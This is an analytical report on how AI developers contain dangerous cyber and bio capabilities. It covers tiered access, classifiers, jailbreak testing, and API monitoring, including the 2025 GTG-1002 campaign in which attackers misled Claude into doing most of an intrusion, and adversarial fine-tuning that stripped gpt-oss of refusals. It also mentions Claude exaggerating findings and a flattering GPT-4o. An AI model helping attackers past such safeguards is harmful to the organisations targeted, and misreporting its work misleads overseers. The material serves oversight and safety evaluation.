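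The classifiers make a big difference to what a user can do. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defences missing. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On ExploitBench, a test using 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

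That conclusion compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, rather than with working without AI, so it leaves out any help that Opus 4.8 already gives attackers. It also covers only cases where nobody is trying to get around the classifiers.

Other tests covered people who tried to jailbreak the model. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. But within a few hours, AISI's testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Its claim about Fable 5 is therefore a control claim, and it depends on Anthropic responding when someone eventually gets past the classifiers.

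### What Anthropic concluded about weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

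Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but calls this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is compatible with not crossing CB-2, which depends on whether the model can replace a rare specialist. A model could make a team that already has specialists much faster and more likely to succeed without crossing the threshold.

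The strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three pairs did better than all of them. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

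Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but all six pairs used the model, so the exercise didn't measure how they would have done without it. With so few pairs, a random ranking would also put pairs without a specialist in the top two places one time in five.

Other evidence suggested that the model's help was limited. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic couldn't test whether the biological designs would work. The CB-2 judgement is therefore a close call and doesn't prove that a capable team would get little help.

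The CB-2 judgement and the finding about well-resourced attackers are about what people could do with the model without safeguards, while Anthropic's statements about Fable 5 are about a deployment.

| Anthropic's conclusion | What it concerns | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers | The model | New evidence about its abilities, but not better filters |
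| Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold | The model | Better elicitation, or further training |
| Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8 | The deployment | A jailbreak |
| The catastrophic risk from novel weapons is low, but higher than for any earlier model | Both | Any of the above, theft of the weights, or wider access |

The possibility of theft seriously weakens the last conclusion. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't currently believe that such states are prioritising this. Its judgement that the risk is low therefore depends partly on foreign governments' choices, which Anthropic cannot control and may not find out about in time.

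### Why the vetted partners lost access too

When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that the order covered both products. The jailbreak that reportedly prompted the order let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards should have prevented.

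Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 as well. The Glasswing partners' version already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so they didn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic had approved the partners because they defended important software, but presumably it had not checked the nationality of every employee who used the model.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter, after the government lifted its restrictions. The Center for AI Safety also describes a letter in which US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

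The new filter strengthened the claim that the public cannot use Fable 5 for attacks. It did little to show whether the Glasswing partners could be trusted with Mythos 5, because they were meant to have the capabilities such attacks require.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme addresses the same problem through tiers of access. OpenAI launched it on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reasoned that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning to attack it. OpenAI often can't tell which from the request alone, so it also considers who is asking.

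In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that Trusted Access for Cyber would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI offered this version only to users in the highest tiers. It argued that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and their level of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

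OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the tiers differed in May. The default GPT-5.5 refused a user's request for a demonstration attack on a published software flaw. The version for approved defenders wrote the attack but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the tier above, built a tool for attacking the live target and tested it on a local copy of the vulnerable software.

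OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable. It also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which followed in August, to get better at finding unknown flaws and combining them into attacks. That model did better than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some tests and worse on others. When a developer gives the permissive version its own capability training, it can't rely on tests of the public model, even with its safeguards off, to judge what vetted users can do.

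By then OpenAI had organised access into two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a computer.

| Access in August 2026 | What the user got | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters on cyber requests | 1.5% |
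| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

These figures measure how often each model responded, whether or not its answer worked. For these advanced requests, nearly all the added access comes with Red. Blue makes almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusal training still applies, but it may matter more for ordinary defensive work, which the filters sometimes block by mistake. A safety case that referred only to "vetted users" would hide the difference between a group that gets 2% of the advanced requests answered and one that gets 95%.

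### Getting in, and keeping the account

Individuals apply online and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Vetting for individuals includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the condition of their device. A company called Persona carries out the verification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

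Passing these checks doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share or sell their access, or use it to power a product for their own customers. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model these rules cover.

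Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device. Biometric Update reports that members without one can still use ordinary ChatGPT but lose their trusted access. Under the rules OpenAI announced in May, organisations could instead attest that their sign-in system resisted phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details), which left OpenAI relying on their word.

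### Most of GPT-6 Astra for most people

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, after deciding that the model was its first to reach the Critical level of cyber risk. The broadly available version can review code for security problems and fix them, but it refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is usable in an attack. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) attributes this limit to the model's dual use, since the skills that help a defender find flaws could also help an attacker exploit them.

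OpenAI first gave a small group of "alpha testers" full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that these included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model would help defenders without adding too much risk.

OpenAI released even the restricted version in stages, first to some Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the delay frustrated users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

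Astra also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Access therefore varies even among members of the public, and this part of the scheme relies on OpenAI recognising risky accounts that nobody has formally vetted.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the claim that the public can't misuse it depends heavily on the filters and monitoring around it. OpenAI states that its published capability results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. Without that label, readers could easily have assumed the results showed what any subscriber can do.

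### What an identity check establishes

If an identity check works, the developer knows which real person is behind the account. That makes a ban harder and slower for an attacker to evade, and it may deter some people from applying.

The identity check reveals much less about why the person wants access. A criminal can have a valid passport, and so can an employee who later becomes disgruntled. OpenAI's questions about employers and intended uses provide some evidence of purpose, but applicants can lie. Even a professional security tester might use the model to attack a company that never hired them. OpenAI's rules forbid this, but the model often can't distinguish an unauthorized attack on a website from a test its owner is paying for, because the requests can be identical.

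An identity check also can't show that the approved person is still the one using the account. The passkey requirement helps, because someone who steals a member's password can't log in without the physical key, which is very hard to copy. But the passkey protects only the login, so malicious software on the member's computer may be able to send requests afterward.

A passkey also does not stop members from sharing access willingly. They could log in and let a friend use the computer, or pass on the model's answers. Rules against sharing give the developer grounds to close an account, but only if it notices the sharing. An approved company also decides which of its employees use the model, so OpenAI may know very little about the person using it, even if it has verified the company thoroughly.

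### From "nobody can" to "the group will not"

The template by Goemans and colleagues supports a claim that people of a certain skill cannot use a model to carry out an attack. Anthropic can't make such a claim about well-resourced groups with unsafeguarded Mythos 5, because it believes that the model would help them significantly. A developer in this position has to make a claim more like this:

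> Nobody outside the vetted group can use the model's full capabilities to cause serious harm, and nobody inside the group will.

The first half is a control claim, which holds only if the public version's safeguards resist jailbreaks, the weights stay secure and outsiders stay out of members' accounts. The developer can test much of this by paying people to attack the safeguards and the login system.

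The second half is the developer's prediction that members of the group won't do what the safeguards prevent everyone else from doing, even though they can. Tests of the model can show how much damage a dishonest member could do, but evidence about how many members are dishonest has to come from how the developer chose them and what they have done since.

The prediction also gets harder to defend as the group grows. If each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of serious misuse, whether by its owner or by someone who has taken it over, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. To be 95% confident of no serious misuse in the larger group that year, the developer would need to reduce the risk per account to about one in 100,000.

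These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats accounts as independent, although one phishing campaign could compromise many at once. But OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals, and it would be very surprising if none of them misused the model or lost control of an account. Claiming that a group of that size will not misuse the model is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that misuse will be rare and that the developer will catch it before it does serious harm. This makes monitoring essential. That is presumably one reason Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, and OpenAI may limit permissive models for customers whose requests it cannot see.

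A small group like Anthropic's first Glasswing partners is easier to vouch for. But an organisation can have many employees, so there may be far more people with access than there are partners. A careful developer would count those people and any automated agents running under their accounts.

### What defenders gain, and who is left out

The case for vetted access is that defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. To check that a repair works, a security team may have to attack the repaired system. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across leading models. If a developer had to give everyone the same access, it would either obstruct these defenders or help attackers.

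The more permissive models also seem to be useful. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google. It also says it found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel (its core) that could give an attacker extra privileges. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and its own researchers made the discoveries, so these examples are better evidence of what the model can do for experts than of what the average approved member gains.

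The most obvious drawback of vetting is that it can exclude legitimate defenders. A volunteer who maintains important software may lack an established company's documents or standing. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community, which is a sensible way to ration access but probably favours organisations that are already well known. Fable 5's withdrawal also showed that a government can suddenly make nationality a condition of access. Excluded defenders can still use the public models, but those models refuse some of the work defenders need to do.

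How much this matters depends partly on what tools attackers have. If open models catch up within months, as AISI's findings suggest they might, people OpenAI turned away could face attackers with comparable tools. Those people could then use the open models too, but unlike approved defenders, they would not have had months to find and fix flaws beforehand.

Approved users still give up some privacy. They have to provide a government ID and information about their device, and some security researchers have good reasons to stay anonymous, particularly if they investigate government surveillance. Users' requests may also describe unfixed flaws, so a developer that stores those requests to catch misuse creates a collection that attackers would want to steal.

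Outsiders also have to trust the developer's judgement. OpenAI says it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wants clear, objective criteria. But according to its help page, OpenAI reviews requests before enabling access, and the page lists factors without explaining how much each one counts. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security tools a critical source of revenue, so it earns money from the customers it approves. It also has a strong interest in avoiding a scandal, but that interest may be weaker when a large customer is waiting for approval.

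Some of the objections conflict. Admitting more people would reduce exclusion but make it harder to claim that nobody in the group will misuse the model, while stricter checks would support that claim but reduce privacy. Giving many people modest access and a few people full access, as OpenAI does with Blue and Red, seems a reasonable compromise. It would be easier to trust if an independent auditor could see how many applicants OpenAI had approved, how many it had later removed, and what those it removed had done.

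## Monitoring in practice: the espionage campaign reported by Anthropic in 2025

A developer that says it monitors its API usually assumes that it can see misuse, that it will recognise it in time, and that its response will stop the harm. A hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 shows that one of these assumptions can hold while the others fail.

### What happened

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The group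 got Claude to take part by misrepresenting its purpose.

People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

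These estimates probably leave out a lot of human effort, because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build the software that directed Claude and that this was the hardest part. People also had to check Claude's work, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. GTG-1002 was a skilled team that used Claude to save a great deal of labour, so its success is weak evidence about what a novice could do.

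After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities. It published its report in November 2025.

### Which assumptions held

The assumption that Anthropic could see the misuse was correct. The requests went through its servers, and it could later reconstruct the campaign in some detail. But it had to look at many requests together, because each task looked legitimate by itself. At the peak of the campaign, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, much faster than people can work. (Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

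Anthropic did not recognise the misuse in time to protect every target. It hasn't said how many intrusions happened before it noticed the group and how many happened during the ten-day investigation, but either way the attackers got in before Anthropic shut them out.

Anthropic also hasn't published the date the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. That pattern would be hard to see in less than a couple of weeks of logs, though some of those weeks may have come after detection.

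Ten days is a fast response by the one-month rule that Clymer and colleagues propose for a safeguarded assistant, but it is slow compared with this attack. The two examples took Claude 3 to 10 hours in total, so an attacker whose account stayed active for even two more days could have broken into another network and extracted the data from a database.

The response also doesn't seem to have ended the harm to organisations that the group had already entered. Banning accounts can't recover stolen data or remove an intruder from a victim's network. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account so that the attackers could return. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who might not have needed Claude. Only the victims could remove these intruders, and Anthropic hasn't reported how many did. The bans may have protected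 some of the other targets, although some of those attacks had perhaps already failed.

A developer could cite this case to show that it can detect misuse of its API. To claim that monitoring prevents harm, it would need to compare how long an attacker needs to do serious damage with how long the developer takes to notice and remove the attacker.

### Doubts about the evidence

All of this relies on Anthropic's account, which outsiders can check only in part. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. The commentary *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these traces to find out whether the same campaign hit them. Beaumont added that the attackers' techniques were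 all standard and that defenders can already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with whom it had agreements, but did not want to release them publicly.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes a stronger objection from Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things "that nobody else can".

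These are good reasons to be cautious about the 80 to 90% figure. They matter less for the three assumptions, because monitoring can fail however much of the work the model did. Anthropic also had little reason to invent intrusions that its monitoring had failed to prevent, although some critics suspected the report was marketing for Claude's abilities.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a major American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. If she is right, Anthropic caught a group that wasn't trying very hard to hide, and a more careful group might have gone undetected for much longer. Even if she is wrong, a developer can report only the campaigns it has noticed, so its published cases will tend to make its monitoring look better than it is.

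### Logs, users and reviewers

To catch a campaign like this one, a developer needs access to earlier requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, starting in June 2026. Anthropic argues that state-sponsored espionage becomes visible only when automated systems can compare many requests. The logs also help with jailbreaks, since some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. But 30 days may be too short to catch an attacker who spreads the work over several months, unless the system flags something early. Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer.

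The developer also needs to know who is using the model. Its customer is often a company that has built a product on the API, and the developer may have no direct contact with that product's users. If one of them uses the model to attack a network, banning the company would cut off the other users too, so the developer needs the company's help to identify the attacker.

Finally, somebody has to review the alerts and be able to act on them. Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can when an automated system flags them. A safety case should specify how quickly they do this, including at night and on weekends, because an attacker could continue for two days if nobody reviews alerts until Monday.

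### When the developer keeps no logs

Zero data retention removes most of what such reviewers would look at. OpenAI's older checks for these customers, which assess each interaction separately, might have flagged some of GTG-1002's tasks but could not have detected the sustained pattern that led to the group's discovery.

When OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber in April 2026, it warned that its permissive cyber models might come with limits on uses it couldn't see, particularly under zero data retention, according to Help Net Security. The warning applied especially to customers on third-party platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user, the user's systems and the purpose of a request.

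OpenAI's later rules are more specific. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. An organisation approved for GPT-6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised models, can use it without retention only after setting up Private Safety Processing, the system OpenAI previewed in August. An automated reviewer looks for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

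Anthropic at first required business customers to accept the 30-day logs if they wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's approach. Many customers in regulated industries found the requirement difficult. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers hold the logs and send alerts to their own reviewers.

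| Arrangement | Who keeps the content | Can automated checks compare requests over time? | Who can review a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's zero data retention | Not OpenAI | No | Only the customer, if it has kept a copy |
| The same with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Yes | The customer, while OpenAI sees the type and severity |
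| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or a cloud platform | Yes | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | Yes | The customer's own staff |

Letting customers hold the logs protects their privacy and still allows the developer's software to look for patterns. This works well against a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a customer's password, since the customer will want to catch them, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company set up by a group like GTG-1002 would receive the alerts about its own campaign. OpenAI also gets a signal, so it can still close such an account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic could do if a customer ignored an alert. Both companies would also need to prevent dishonest customers from deleting or altering the logs.

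Until Anthropic's new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, even though Anthropic had just explained that analysing each interaction and then discarding it was not enough. These customers were presumably established companies, and Fable's classifiers still applied. But a claim in a safety case that Anthropic kept 30 days of logs for all use of Fable would have been wrong during that period.

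OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would give an attacker warning to leave. It also can't recover requests it has already discarded.

### Resale and stolen access

If a customer resells access, the developer may see a single account used by many people it doesn't know. OpenAI bans selling or passing on trusted access. Without that ban, a reseller could let others bypass the identity checks of the tiered programmes, because OpenAI would have vetted only the reseller.

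OpenAI and Anthropic both use large cloud platforms, which are a more legitimate kind of intermediary. OpenAI offers Daybreak models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. Anthropic says its retention rules "follow the model" onto such platforms, but on Bedrock, Amazon keeps the retained data. A developer that relies on this data in its safety case should therefore explain how its own reviewers get access to it and how long that takes.

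A ban on resale does little to stop theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal customers' API keys (the codes that let software use an account) and sell them through unauthorised resellers. Activity on a stolen key then appears to come from its rightful owner, who may have passed every identity check.

### Did detection get faster?

The same report, published in September 2026, covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began working on early detection of autonomous attacks. The report's accounts of hacking cases don't state how long each one lasted before Anthropic noticed, so they don't show whether the company had become quicker at detecting attacks.

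The details they do include are discouraging. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack several other organisations. A politically motivated hacker, working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One criminal group went from a stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so campaigns that it stopped within an hour may be missing. It reports no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards and, for most customers, retained logs. That could mean that the safeguards work, or that nobody has noticed the misuse yet. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study shows that Anthropic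 bans many attackers, but not how quickly it does so.

Monitoring worked better against some propaganda campaigns. Anthropic removed an account that had produced at least 8,913 articles for a network of about 70 fake news sites before the network had much of a real audience. A propagandist has to publish material and wait for people to believe it, so the developer has more time to act than it would against a hacker who can steal a database in hours. In another case, involving Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, Anthropic began investigating only after outside researchers tipped it off.

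The newer report addresses one of the complaints about GTG-1002 by publishing indicators of compromise for several hacking cases. To show whether detection is improving, Anthropic would also need to publish the dates of the first malicious request, the first alert and the last ban in each case.

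## Fine-tuning access and released weights: gpt-oss and Inkling

When Anthropic caught GTG-1002, it could ban the group's accounts, and it knew which version of Claude the attackers had used. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model can no longer be sure how each customer's version behaves. If it releases the weights, it also can't ban anyone from using the model. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released those of Inkling in July 2026. Before release, both companies retrained their models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. OpenAI argued that even a retrained gpt-oss would stay below the company's threshold for serious danger, while Thinking Machines argued only that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open models people could already download.

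### What a user can change by training a model

An attacker who can train a model may remove its refusals or teach it dangerous skills. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that enough training and data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant designs can only make this harder.

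Teaching a model new skills is harder because it takes suitable data and some expertise. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers can unintentionally give a model dangerous abilities by training it for ordinary science or security work. If a company publishes a model improved in this way, an attacker gets the improvement without having to do the training.

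### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers supply their own data and can write much of the training procedure, but the model stays on computers that Thinking Machines controls. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that such a service allows worse misuse than an ordinary API, but says it is less risky than releasing weights.

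| What the developer can do | Hosted fine-tuning | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check who the user is | Yes, before opening an account | No, since anyone can pass on a copy |
| Inspect the training data | Yes, though harmful data may look harmless | No |
| Test the retrained model | Yes | Only if someone publishes it |
| Monitor use | Yes | No |
| Ban a user | Yes | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only from its own services |

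A developer that offers fine-tuning still has to show that these measures work. Casper and colleagues note that in several studies, researchers brought out harmful behaviour by fine-tuning models through hosted services. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can do the same. A provider that screens its customers' data therefore can't assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests after training, and should test the retrained model too.

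A developer can roll back a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face also has at least one unofficial copy of Inkling already, a page titled *Inkling* that is an "independent mirror" with no connection to Thinking Machines.

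Thinking Machines offers Inkling both through its fine-tuning service, Tinker, and as downloadable weights, which makes Tinker's controls much less useful for this model. A customer banned from Tinker can download the same weights, though they would need a lot of hardware to use them. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists eight or sixteen high-end data-centre chips to run the full version, depending on the type of chip, and four or eight for a compressed version. Retraining usually takes more. An attacker with money can rent the chips, but losing a Tinker account might stop a novice. Hardware is a weaker barrier for smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

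### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the attacker themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who still could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the data analyst with $1,000 in the template by Goemans and colleagues, but is suitable for weights that a skilled person can retrain and share.

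OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with dangerous requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the kind of answer the trainer wants. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then made one version as good as it could at biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another at hacking, with practice puzzles. It did not release either version.

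Wallace and colleagues' main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On one set of written questions about making biological weapons, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Testing the released version alone would not have shown how much the model knew.

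The retrained model did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, scoring below the experts even after training on that kind of problem. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. On four other tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

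In cybersecurity the training made little difference. The ordinary gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so refusals were not hiding any of its abilities. After the training, its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model completed any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks unaided.

Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, which a person working with the model might be able to correct. OpenAI also ran a version of the network tests in which the models received a rough plan of the attack, but its two accounts of the result seem to conflict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that no model completed any scenario even with the plan, whereas Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were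 given hints". The discrepancy matters a lot for a claim about people using the model, because the plan is the closest thing in the study to a human partner, though it hardly affects a claim about the model alone.

Repeated attempts could also make up for some of the model's lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

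OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI released the weights after also concluding that this would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, since at least one existing open model scored nearly as well on most of the tests.

### How much margin gpt-oss had

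Since OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss, it needed a wide margin of safety, but that margin is hard to measure. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and objected that the company had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them with METR. Outsiders can compare gpt-oss with o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from the threshold.

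"Slightly worse than o3" is less reassuring than it sounds, because there are signs that o3 was itself close to High. METR describes it that way because it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on the one about faulty protocols. In July 2025, three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had also started treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology.

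Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training datasets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Attackers can also use tools and data that become available later on the same weights.

Another gap METR mentions is that OpenAI's threat model left out organisations with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR was therefore not asked what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively and then published the resulting model. Over several years, such a release seems at least as likely as a criminal spending a million dollars on training.

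OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR had marked as highly urgent. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It also did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, so its review supports the quality of the tests more than the decision to release the weights.

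### What Thinking Machines tested before releasing Inkling

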